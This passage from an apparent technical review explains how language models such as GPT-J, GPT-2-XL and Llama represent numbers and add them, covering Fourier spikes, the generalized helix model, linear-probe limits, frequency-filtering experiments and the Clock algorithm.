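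To test whether the wave pattern has a causal effect, Štefánik and colleagues took problems that a model had answered wrongly and moved its internal vectors toward the pattern for the right answer. Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the experiment shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not that the model would have found the answer alone.

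### When a spike hides the residue

The strong results above all come from reading the vectors. The earlier warning that a spectrum cannot replace that step rests on a theorem by Fu and colleagues. Let T be a period that divides N, the number of number tokens. Call the average vector of all numbers with residue r the class average μ(r), and the average of all N vectors μ. The total power at the harmonics of T is

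Φ_T = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖²

and it equals N times the mean squared distance of the class averages from μ:

Φ_T = N · (1/T) · Σ ‖μ(r) − μ‖², with the sum running over r = 0, 1, …, T−1

Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any power C > 0 and any margin ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier is right more than a fraction 1/T + ε of the time.

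In words, power at the harmonics of T is necessary for reading n mod T but not sufficient.

The first part is slightly too strong if "linear probe" covers every linear rule. If the numbers 0 to 5 have the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, −2, the even and odd numbers both average zero, so Φ_2 = 0. The rule "positive means odd" is still right for four of the six. The argument does hold for the logistic regression that Fu and colleagues use. When the classes have equal averages and equal sizes, the best fit to the training data gives every coordinate a weight of zero, so the probe can only guess.

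For the second part, they write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the residue and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. For T = 10, the number 57 has r = 7 and m = 5. The embedding is a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

The average of a residue class is A·r plus a term in B that is the same for every class. The distances between class averages, and therefore Φ_T, depend only on A. The scatter within a class depends only on B, because all its members have the same r.

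Fu and colleagues illustrate this with T = 10, N = 1000 and A = 5, once with B = 0.03 and once with B = 31. The case B = 50 is worth adding:

| B | Gap between neighboring class averages | Scatter within a class (standard deviation) | Wave at period 10, relative to nearby periods | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.87 | about 1,700 times as strong | 100% |
| 31 | 5 | 895 | 1.6 times as strong | 10.9% |
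| 50 | 5 | 1,443 | equally strong | 10.9% |

With B = 0.03, the coordinates of numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those of numbers ending in 8 start at 40. A linear classifier on a single coordinate divides the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, which is enough to separate the digits here. With B = 31, the coordinates of numbers ending in 7 range from 35 to 3,104, and numbers with every other ending fall among them. Any long interval contains about equally many numbers of each ending, so the classifier can do little better than guess. Φ_10 is 206,250 in all three cases.

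With B = 50, the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, a plain number line, which produces no spike at period 10. But Φ_10 is as large as before, because numbers ending in 7 are on average slightly larger than numbers ending in 6. So variation in size across blocks of ten can alone mask the residue, and Φ_T can be large without a visible spike.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a probe may be able to cancel even a strong size component in one coordinate by using others. If a second coordinate contained m alone, the probe could subtract B times that coordinate from the first and recover A·r exactly. The residue is lost only when its signal lies along directions with a lot of scatter that nothing else in the vector can cancel. The power spectrum adds up all coordinates and discards their directions, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

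This is not only a theoretical possibility. Fu and colleagues trained several models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a newer kind of recurrent network) and an LSTM (an older kind). All three developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes on their embeddings gave these values of Cohen's κ, in percent:

| System | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 |
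|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Frequency of each number in the text | chance | chance |

The LSTM has more power at the harmonics of 10 than the transformer. To explain the LSTM's failure, Fu and colleagues searched for the direction with the highest ratio of scatter between classes to scatter within them. The LSTM's best ratio is about a hundredth of the transformer's. A later section on training covers which features of the data and the network make residues readable.

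Linear probes can also understate what a vector contains. The transformer's κ is 85.4 for n mod 10 but only 63.5 for n mod 5, although the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. Computing n mod 5 from the mod-10 probe's answers would give a κ of at least 83. A likely reason for the gap is that digits such as 3 and 8, which leave the same remainder, lie on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, so no straight line can separate them from the other digits. A linear probe for n mod 5 therefore needs a period-5 circle, which is apparently less clean.

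For residues that the last digit does not determine, the 300M models do much worse. They reach a κ of 34.9 for n mod 4 and stay near chance for n mod 3, 7 and 9. Larger pretrained models are different (κ in percent again, with negative values meaning slightly below chance):

| Model | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
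| Mamba-2.8B | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

Language models thus also store residues that do not fit base 10. For example, n mod 3, the last digit of n in base 3, can be read almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, even though Levy and Geva could read complete base-3 numbers from its later layers only 6% of the time. Residues determined by the last decimal digit are readable even in the smallest models, while the others become readable mostly in larger ones.

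### Readable residues that a model may not use

A residue that probes can read from a model's vectors may still play no part in its answer. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to extract a single digit of a number in a given base, which it did with 99.83% accuracy. Linear probes could read the intermediate results of the obvious step-by-step method from the transformer's vectors. But when Darade and Thorat traced the path by which information reached the output, they found that it did not carry those results.

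*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports similar evidence from several larger and newer open models. Probes in the second half of the network identified the last digit of a count correctly 61% to 85% of the time in three models, including gemma-4-26b, and 33% to 42% of the time in the two gpt-oss models. With shuffled labels, accuracy was at most 22%. In the two models with the strongest digit code, changing the vectors at the layer where the code peaked did not affect the answer. The digit code had a causal role only in gemma-4-26b.

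Storing the residues of the inputs also differs from computing the residue of their sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports results from linear probes on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. For prompts of the form a+b=, the probes identified the last digit correctly 87.0% of the time for a, 98.1% for b, and only 12.7% for the sum, where guessing gives 10%.

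## The helix model of both components

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark combined size and residues in one formula for number vectors. They had found both a line and Fourier spikes in GPT-J. Periodic components alone seemed insufficient to them because it is hard to see how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from remainders alone. Their formula, the generalized helix, therefore has one linear term and several circles.

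### The formula

For a number a, the formula predicts the residual vector at a's token position as

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. C is a matrix with one column for each value. Each column is a direction in the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates in GPT-J. The product C · B(a) is the sum of the nine directions, each multiplied by its value. With one circle and the linear term, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The generalized helix has four circles that share an axis.

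The values for 17, 27 and 18 show what each term does:

| Term | 17 | 27 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 17 | 27 | 18 |
| cosine, period 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| sine, period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine, period 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| sine, period 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| cosine, period 10 | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| sine, period 10 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| cosine, period 100 | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.43 |
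| sine, period 100 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Because 17 and 27 have the same last digit, they sit at the same point on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. Only the linear term and the period-100 circle separate them. The shorter-period circles mostly separate 17 from 18. If every circle has radius 1, the two numbers are 2 apart on the period-2 circle, where they sit on opposite sides, 1.18 apart on the period-5 circle, 0.62 apart on the period-10 circle and only 0.06 apart on the period-100 circle.

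The table also shows why a circle needs both a cosine and a sine. The period-5 cosine is the same for 17 and 18, so only the sine distinguishes them, while for period 10 only the cosine does. Period 2 needs only a cosine because its sine is zero for every whole number, so the formula has eight working terms. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) drop the period-2 sine in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, where they use the same helix as a training target.

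*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes numbers in Llama-3.1-8B using the four circles and no line. Each circle gives one remainder, so the model would store 17 as the remainders 1, 2, 7 and 17. These remainders are enough to identify any number below 100, so it is unclear whether the line adds anything.

### Fitting the helix

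Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the formula separately at each layer:

1. They collect the residual vectors at the position of a in prompts of the form a+b=, for a from 0 to 99.
2. They use PCA to reduce each vector to 100 coordinates.
3. They use linear regression to find the 100×9 matrix that best predicts these coordinates from B(a).
4. They reverse the PCA, which turns this matrix into C, with 4,096 rows.

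The second step should lose no information here, although it appears to discard most of the vector. Attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so the vector at a cannot depend on b, and there are only 100 different vectors. These span at most 99 dimensions around their average.

The regression has little room to overfit because it fits eight useful weights to 100 values for each coordinate. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted helices with one, two or three circles. They tried every combination of the four periods and kept the one that did best in the patching test below.

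The lengths of C's columns give the sizes of the circles. In GPT-J's embeddings, circles with longer periods tend to be larger, and the period-100 circle is the largest. The linear column's length can't be compared with the others, because a runs up to 99 while a sine or cosine never exceeds 1.

The columns are mostly perpendicular, except that the linear term overlaps with the period-100 sine. A number's position on one circle can therefore change without affecting its position on the others, which makes each circle easy to read separately. However, this is not strong evidence of a special design, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of only about 1/64.

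*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports similar geometry for sums in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 18, the probe directions for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 are all perpendicular except the sine and cosine directions for period 20, which have a cosine similarity of −0.21.

### Patching the fitted vector into GPT-J

A formula can fit the vectors well and still miss the part the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore used activation patching to insert the fitted vector for a into GPT-J and measured how much the logit of a+b rose. GPT-J answers 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums correctly, and they used only prompts from among those.

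They compared the helix with the actual vector and with three other approximations:

| Inserted vector | What it contains | Mean logit gain at best layer | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vector | everything | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | line and four circles | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles only | four circles | 6.83 | 82% |
| PCA | first nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | a, a², …, a⁹ | 3.09 | 37% |

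The best layer need not be the same for every row.

PCA is a demanding comparison because it uses each number's real position along the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. The helix predicts those positions from a formula and still does better. A likely reason is that the fast circles are small and add little to the total variation, so the first nine components may leave some of them out even though addition depends on them.

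The polynomial is close to a size-only fit. A ninth-degree polynomial can change direction at most eight times, which is enough to follow a line or one full turn of the period-100 circle almost exactly. A wave of period 10 changes direction about 20 times between 0 and 99, so the polynomial misses nearly all of it. Slowly varying information alone therefore recovers a little over a third of the full gain. That share may overstate its usefulness, because the test measures only the logit of the correct answer. A vector with the right size but the wrong last digit could raise that logit along with the logits of nearby numbers.

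The fits were also much better on the residual stream after the first layer than on the embeddings. GPT-J's first layer therefore seems to help put numbers into a form that later layers can use.

### Controls

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for overfitting by fitting the helix on 80% of the numbers and patching with the other 20%. The helix and the circles still did better than PCA on these held-out numbers, so the fit must have captured a regular pattern and not just a separate adjustment for each number.

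They also shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the vector for 17 might carry the label 64. Eight unrelated features would explain about 8% of the variance in 100 points by chance, but the shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the model's answer. The formula is therefore not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary set of vectors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the vectors vary smoothly with the number. They fitted a line and a period-100 circle to the vectors for all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected those for 3, 13, …, 93 into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This supports the idea that the vectors lie on a continuous curve, but it also suggests that the slow terms can place a number only to within a few units.

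The ablation test removed only the helix directions from the vector at token a. This damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector, so GPT-J relies heavily on this small subspace. Because the test removed the line and all four circles together, it cannot show which of them matters most.

The patching results also hold for the second number, b, and they replicate in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix and the circles beat the other approximations for most choices of the number of terms. In Pythia, the best helix with one circle uses period 100, the best with two uses 10 and 100, and the best with three uses 5, 10 and 100. All of these helices include the line, so the period-100 circle seems to capture something useful that the line does not.

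There is good evidence that the helix captures most of what these models use from a two-digit number in addition. It is less complete for other tasks, and PCA did better on three of the five others that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried.

### The small gap between helix and circles

Removing the line only lowers the gain from 7.21 to 6.83. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model mainly uses Fourier features to add. That conclusion is reasonable if "Fourier features" includes the period-100 circle, but it would be a mistake to conclude that addition hardly uses the numbers' size.

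The circles-only fit still contains a lot of information about size. The numbers 0 to 99 go around the period-100 circle once, so each number has its own position, 3.6 degrees from the next. Its angle therefore gives its approximate size.

The four circles can reproduce at most 62% of the variance of a straight line from 0 to 99, nearly all of it through the period-100 circle. The gap of 0.38 logits measures what the remaining 38% adds to the circles. Some of the gap may also be noise, since there were only 100 pairs of prompts.

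The copy is worst at the ends, where it puts 0 at 46 and 99 at 53 because the two numbers are neighbors on the period-100 circle. If GPT-J uses the line for size, the helix should have its biggest advantage over the circles for numbers near 0 and 99. The table's averages can't be used to test this prediction.

A more direct test would fit only periods 2, 5 and 10. This fit would give 7, 17, 27 and every other number ending in 7 the same vector, removing all information about size. Together with the polynomial fit, which removes nearly all the residue information, it would show how much each component contributes and how much depends on having both. Of these two fits, the published comparison includes only the polynomial.

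The steering experiments in *Arithmetic in the Wild* have a similar limitation. The researchers changed the circles for the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, without any linear term, and moved the model's answers toward chosen targets from 0 to 23. For addition, however, the circles again included the slow periods 20, 50 and 100. They left out all the slow circles only for questions about weekdays, where the seven targets fit within one cycle of ten. They also had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so other parts of the vector probably pull the answer back toward the original sum.

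### Beyond two digits

The restriction to numbers below 100 favors the circles, because over a wider range they cannot distinguish numbers that differ by 100. All four periods divide 100, so 17 and 117 are at the same point on every circle, and only the linear term separates them.

Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gets the last two digits of a sum right but the hundreds digit wrong. When *Arithmetic in the Wild* transplanted the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. The paper suggests this happens because the model never needs a hundreds digit when it reasons about months.

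Adding a line may not be enough for GPT-J, because its first principal component jumps at 100. A helix for all its number tokens might need a separate line for three-digit numbers, or another circle with a long period. Hong and colleagues kept the line and added a circle of period 1,000 when they needed a helix for numbers up to 999.

In one experiment, small models were trained with an extra loss that pulls the number vectors toward a helix. In a model with 53 million parameters, this raised accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. A shuffled helix, which assigns the same set of points to the wrong numbers, made the model worse. This is good evidence that the helix helps models learn addition, including three-digit addition, but not that models trained in the usual way arrive at the same arrangement.

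### Why the period-2 spike depends on the sample

The choice of periods also has a weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the period-2 spike when they analyzed 360 numbers, but not with 361. The extra number can hardly have changed what GPT-J stores, and the difference could simply come from the arithmetic of the Fourier transform.

For N numbers, the transform measures only the periods N/k, where k is a whole number. With N = 360, k = 180 gives a period of exactly 2. With N = 361, a period of 2 would need k = 180.5, which does not exist. The transform spreads the wave over the neighboring values of k instead, and the nearest one keeps only 64% of its height:

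| Period | k needed for N = 361 | Height kept at the nearest k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180.5 | 64% |
| 5 | 72.2 | 94% |
| 10 | 36.1 | 98% |

Period 2 falls exactly halfway between two values of k, the worst possible position, while periods 5 and 10 are nearly unaffected. This would explain why only the period-2 spike disappears. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the sensitivity as a limitation of their Fourier analysis. They keep period 2 because it helps in the patching test and later neurons respond to it.

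The same arithmetic affects period 100. With 360 numbers, the transform measures periods of 90 and 120 but none in between, so the spectrum can show strong slow components without a distinct peak at 100. The 1,000 number tokens that Fu and colleagues analyzed avoid both problems because 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 1,000.

### Circles that change size

The generalized helix adds size and residues, so each circle has the same radius for small and large numbers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested other shapes in the same three models. The researchers fitted six candidates to the residual stream at the equals sign, in two-digit addition and multiplication, and scored them with a Bayesian method that penalizes unnecessary flexibility. The candidates included a line, a circle, a helix with a single circle, a torus (two circles with different periods)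 and a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value).

A ribbon or a torus won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner. The torus fits easily with the generalized helix, which already has several circles. The ribbon differs from the helix because its radius depends on the value. If an operand followed a period-10 ribbon, 17 and 97 would lie in the same direction from the center of the circle but at different distances. The formula would then need extra terms such as a·cos(2πa/10), and size and residue would no longer be fully separate components.

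This result does not rule out the original fit, because it describes the equals sign, where the model has already combined the two numbers, and the candidate helix had only one circle. Kumar and colleagues also found that a quantity's apparent shape often comes from a related quantity. For example, the last digit of a product depends on the last digits of the two numbers, so it can appear to have a shape that belongs to them. By their criterion, this was true of 81% of the 1,330 cases they could test. A helix that fits one quantity at the equals sign may therefore belong to another. This is less of a concern at the first number's position, where the model has not yet processed the rest of the sum.

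## How GPT-2-XL's layers use low and high frequencies in addition

The helix describes how a model stores a number, but not which layers use its low frequencies and which use its high ones. Zhou and colleagues had studied this in GPT-2-XL in 2024. They were the first to distinguish how a language model approximates the size of a sum from how it computes the sum's remainders exactly.

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, and without extra training it can barely add. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found that it solves 8% of sums with results up to 99 and 0% of a set with larger numbers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on 27,400 addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". Each number being added was at most 260, so no answer exceeded 520 and every answer was a single token.

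The fine-tuned model solved 99.74% of 3,420 held-out problems correctly. The full dataset has roughly one problem for each pair of numbers, ignoring order, so almost all the test pairs were new to the model. It must have learned a method for adding, not just memorized answers.

### Approximation and classification

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to follow a sum through the layers. It applies the model's output matrix to the residual vector after each layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer is rarely correct but often within 10 of the correct one. The exact answer appears only in later layers.

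They also applied the output matrix to the output of each attention part and each MLP separately. For 15+93=108, they found two patterns in the scores:

- In approximation, a component raises the scores of numbers close to the answer, such as 105 to 111.
- In classification, a component raises the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as the answer, such as all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8.

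The MLP in layer 33 favors even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favors numbers ending in 8. The attention module in layer 40 produces waves with periods 5 and 10. Most MLPs also favor numbers near 108, while nearly all the attention modules classify numbers by remainder. A single component can do both by combining a preference for even numbers with a broad preference for numbers around 108.

Averaged over the test set and the last 15 layers, the scores from both MLPs and attention peak at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the MLPs also produce strong low-frequency components. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result when they wrote the problems as "15,93+".

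The peaks at short periods are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-2-XL uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, and its number embeddings already have peaks at these four periods. Multiplying that matrix by almost any vector would give scores with similar peaks, even if the vector were unrelated to the right answer. Fu and colleagues, who include all four researchers from the GPT-2-XL study, later cited it as an example of inferring too much from a spectrum. The contrast between MLPs and attention is more informative, because the same matrix produced both sets of scores.

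### How five waves pick out 108

The final scores for 15+93 are also a sum of waves. Zhou and colleagues converted the five strongest waves back into scores for individual numbers and added them up, and the total peaked at 108, the correct answer.

The waves include one of period 2, which has its peaks on the even numbers, and one of period 520, which has a single broad peak somewhere near 108. The model places the peak of the slow wave only roughly. This does little harm, as an idealized example shows. Suppose that four fast waves of periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 all peak at 108, that a slow wave of period 520 peaks at 111 by mistake, and that all five have a height of 1:

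| Number | Slow wave | Four fast waves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.988 | 4.000 | 4.988 |
| 107 | 0.999 | −0.691 | 0.308 |
| 108 | 0.999 | 4.000 | 4.999 |
| 111 | 1.000 | −1.809 | −0.809 |
| 118 | 0.996 | 4.000 | 4.996 |
| 208 | 0.388 | 4.000 | 4.388 |

The slow wave alone would give 111, and the fast waves determine only that the answer ends in 8, as 98, 108 and 118 all do. Together they give 108, the number ending in 8 closest to the slow wave's peak. The slow wave can therefore be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer.

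However, 108 scores only 0.003 higher than 118 here, because a wave of period 520 is almost flat near its peak. A real model needs either much stronger slow waves or some waves of medium period. For example, a wave of period 20 that peaks at 108 would be at its lowest at both 98 and 118.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept only one Fourier component in the output of every attention and MLP module. With only the period-2 component, the model's answer had the correct parity (odd or even) 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 component, the model was wrong about 96.5% of the time, but its answers formed a bell curve around the correct one.

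If that curve is centered on the correct answer, a hit rate of 3.5% implies a standard deviation of about 11, and only about a third of the answers would fall within 5 of the correct one. The period-520 wave would then be too coarse to select the right number even if the last digit were always correct, so other slow waves probably help. This estimate is rough because removing almost everything from each layer also disturbs the layers after it.

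### Removing low or high frequencies

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs both low and high frequencies by using the filter described earlier to remove chosen frequencies from a layer's contribution to the number scores. The filter is a linear projection that removes the directions producing those frequencies and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. It keeps the constant part of the scores, since adding the same amount to every score cannot change the answer.

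The cutoff is again k = 50, a period of 10.4, so the wave of period 10 (k = 52) barely counts as high-frequency. One of the formal definitions in the paper's appendix would put the cutoff at a period of 20.8, but the waves for the last digit are high-frequency with either cutoff.

Only about 1.2% of the variance of a line from 0 to 519 lies at k = 50 or above, so removing the high frequencies leaves a linear size component almost intact.

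Zhou and colleagues applied the filter to all the MLPs, all the attention parts, or both. Without the filter, accuracy is 99.7%. The last column of the table below, which is not from their paper, gives the accuracy expected if the two separate removals had independent effects, calculated by multiplying those effects.

| Frequencies removed | From MLPs only | From attention only | From both | Expected from both if independent |
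|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% | 35.7% |
| High | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% | 77.1% |

Removing frequencies from attention and the MLPs separately suggests a clear division of labor. The model depends heavily on the MLPs' low frequencies but very little on those of attention. It also depends more on attention's high frequencies than on those of the MLPs. The second comparison is more striking because removing the MLPs' high frequencies lowers accuracy by less than two points, even though the high group contains 211 of the 260 frequencies.

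The column for both shows a much less clean division between attention and the MLPs. Removing the MLPs' high frequencies lowers accuracy by 1.6 points when attention is intact, but by 51 points when attention's high frequencies have already been removed. The MLPs therefore do a good deal of classification, and attention can compensate for most of it when theirs is removed. Likewise, removing attention's low frequencies lowers accuracy by less than a point by itself, but by 30 points when the MLPs' low frequencies have already been removed. This kind of backup can make a single ablation misleading.

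Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention mainly classifies, which is fair as long as "mainly" stays in the sentence. Their June 2024 preprint still had the MLPs doing the approximation almost alone, while the conference version adds that attention contributes. (The preprint also has one sentence that swaps "high" and "low". The accuracies and the errors both fit the reading given here, with low frequencies for size and high ones for remainders.)

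### The errors after filtering

The model's errors are better evidence of what the low frequencies do than its accuracies are. After Zhou and colleagues removed the low frequencies from the MLPs, every wrong answer in the test set was off by a multiple of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right but the size of the answer was wrong. For 15+93, which is 108, this would mean answers such as 118 or 58.

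Removing the high frequencies from attention had the opposite effect. The model's answers were still roughly the right size, but the last digit was often wrong. Every error was smaller than 6, so the model might answer 107 or 110.

If the filter had only damaged the model generally, about one wrong answer in ten would have had the right last digit. The two error patterns are also hard to explain if both filters removed the same kind of information. These patterns are the study's best evidence that low frequencies encode the size of the answer and high frequencies encode its last digit.

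The errors also give some support to the choice of cutoff. Zhou and colleagues report results only for k = 50, and a slightly higher cutoff would have put the period-10 wave in the low group. If the low group had contained an important part of the last-digit code, removing it should have caused at least some errors that are not multiples of 10. The exact accuracies could still change with the cutoff, especially if the model relies on waves with periods between 10 and 20.

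Removing the low frequencies from both the MLPs and attention leaves an accuracy of 5.9%, close to what one would expect from a model with no information about size. A model that knew only the last digit of the sum and always guessed the most common sum with that digit would be right about 4% of the time. Removing the low frequencies from only the MLPs leaves an accuracy of 35.9%, far above this, so attention must supply a fair amount of information about size in that case.

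### Size information that the filter misses

The filter identifies a wave only by its effect on the output scores, so it can miss information that a later layer has yet to turn into scores. Attention's output in GPT-2-XL must contain some information about size that the filter misses, because only attention can bring information about 15 and 93 to the final position, including how large they are, and the model still gets 99.1% of sums right after losing all the low frequencies in attention's output. The MLPs then presumably turn this information into low-frequency waves in the scores. The result therefore shows that attention adds little approximation directly to the answer, even though it carries information about size.

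The logit lens has the same limitation. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on later may not appear among the top-ranked tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the lens as a way to see what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing.

The logit lens can be inaccurate at middle layers, partly because they do not store information in the same directions as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) measured a bias of about 4 to 5 bits in the logit lens at most layers, where one bit is a factor of two in probability. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer, which can change the layer at which a computation seems to happen. In one example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a model completes a phrase by going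 from "best" to "worst". The logit lens shows this only in layers 9 to 11, but the tuned lens shows it from layer 3.

The approximate answers in layers 20 to 30 of GPT-2-XL and the remainders may therefore both exist earlier in another form, so the model may not compute them in the order they become visible. A tuned lens might not reveal the order of computation either, because it is trained to match the model's final output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it skips over intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does.

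### Fine-tuning and other models

A bigger worry is that fine-tuning may have created the division of labor. GPT-2-XL could hardly add before fine-tuning, so the original model had no working method to compare with. There are signs that fine-tuning built on something already there. Baeumel and colleagues found that the unmodified model's best numerical guess moves closer to the right answer in its middle and later layers, then moves away again before the end.

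They also studied GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model that can add without fine-tuning. It solved 97% of their small sums and 79% of their large ones. For the large sums, its guesses were reasonably close to the right size around layer 28, and the exact answer usually emerged around layers 35 to 40. This is the same order as in GPT-2-XL, though this study also relied on the logit lens and did not separate low from high frequencies.

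Zhou and colleagues also tested two unmodified models, GPT-J and Phi-2, with four solved examples in each prompt. The scores from both MLPs and attention again had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and most of the models' mistakes were multiples of 10. But Zhou and colleagues published filter results only for the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the evidence from the larger models as preliminary. A copy of GPT-2-XL that learned addition from scratch had no such peaks, so pretraining on ordinary text seems to matter.

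The restriction to single-token answers may matter less than it appears. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for groups of MLP neurons that each respond to one digit position in three-digit sums. They then copied the activity of one group from one sum into another. For example, 347+231 is 578 and 261+512 is 773, so copying the units group's activity from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit of the model's answer, giving 573.

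In Llama 3 8B, this produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of 200 tests for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Similar groups also appeared in Gemma 2 9B, which uses one token per digit. Models can therefore handle the last digit separately without fine-tuning and without whole-number tokens.

The same experiment raises doubts about the role of attention. These groups consist of MLP neurons, and they control the units digit as well as the larger ones, whereas in GPT-2-XL attention appears to contribute most to the last digit. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Baeumel and colleagues searched only the MLPs, and MLPs also do some classification in GPT-2-XL. But the split between MLPs and attention looks more like a feature of one fine-tuned model than a general rule. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves the two numbers to the final position,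 and the MLPs build the periodic code for their sum.

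## How GPT-J and Llama compute sums from periodic features

A model that stores numbers as points on circles can add two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this method in small transformers trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the Clock algorithm, because hours on a clock add the same way, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models also use it for ordinary addition.

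### The Clock algorithm

A network's vectors contain the two coordinates of each point on a circle, its cosine and sine, and not the angle itself. For a circle of period T, let w = 2π/T. The angle-addition identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 6+8, the three fast circles give:

| Period | Point for 6 (cos, sin) | Point for 8 (cos, sin) | Point for the sum | Angle | Remainder |
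|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | 144° | 4 |

The cosine in the last row, for example, is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81.

These circles determine only that the answer ends in 4. The period-100 circle distinguishes 14 from 4 and 24. On that circle, 6 is at 21.6 degrees and 8 is at 28.8 degrees, and their sum, 50.4 degrees, is the position of 14. The method needs no separate carrying step because the angle on the period-100 circle already includes the 1 that a person would carry to the tens column.

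The last step turns the angle into scores. For each candidate answer c, the network computes

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This is largest when c has the same remainder as a+b. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constant for each c, so the output matrix can store them, and the step is a weighted sum.

The difficult step is multiplying a's coordinates by b's. Adding vectors in the residual stream cannot do this, so this step requires a nonlinear operation. An MLP neuron that squared its input would be enough, since (x+y)² contains the term 2xy. Real neurons don't square their inputs exactly, but several together can approximate a product.

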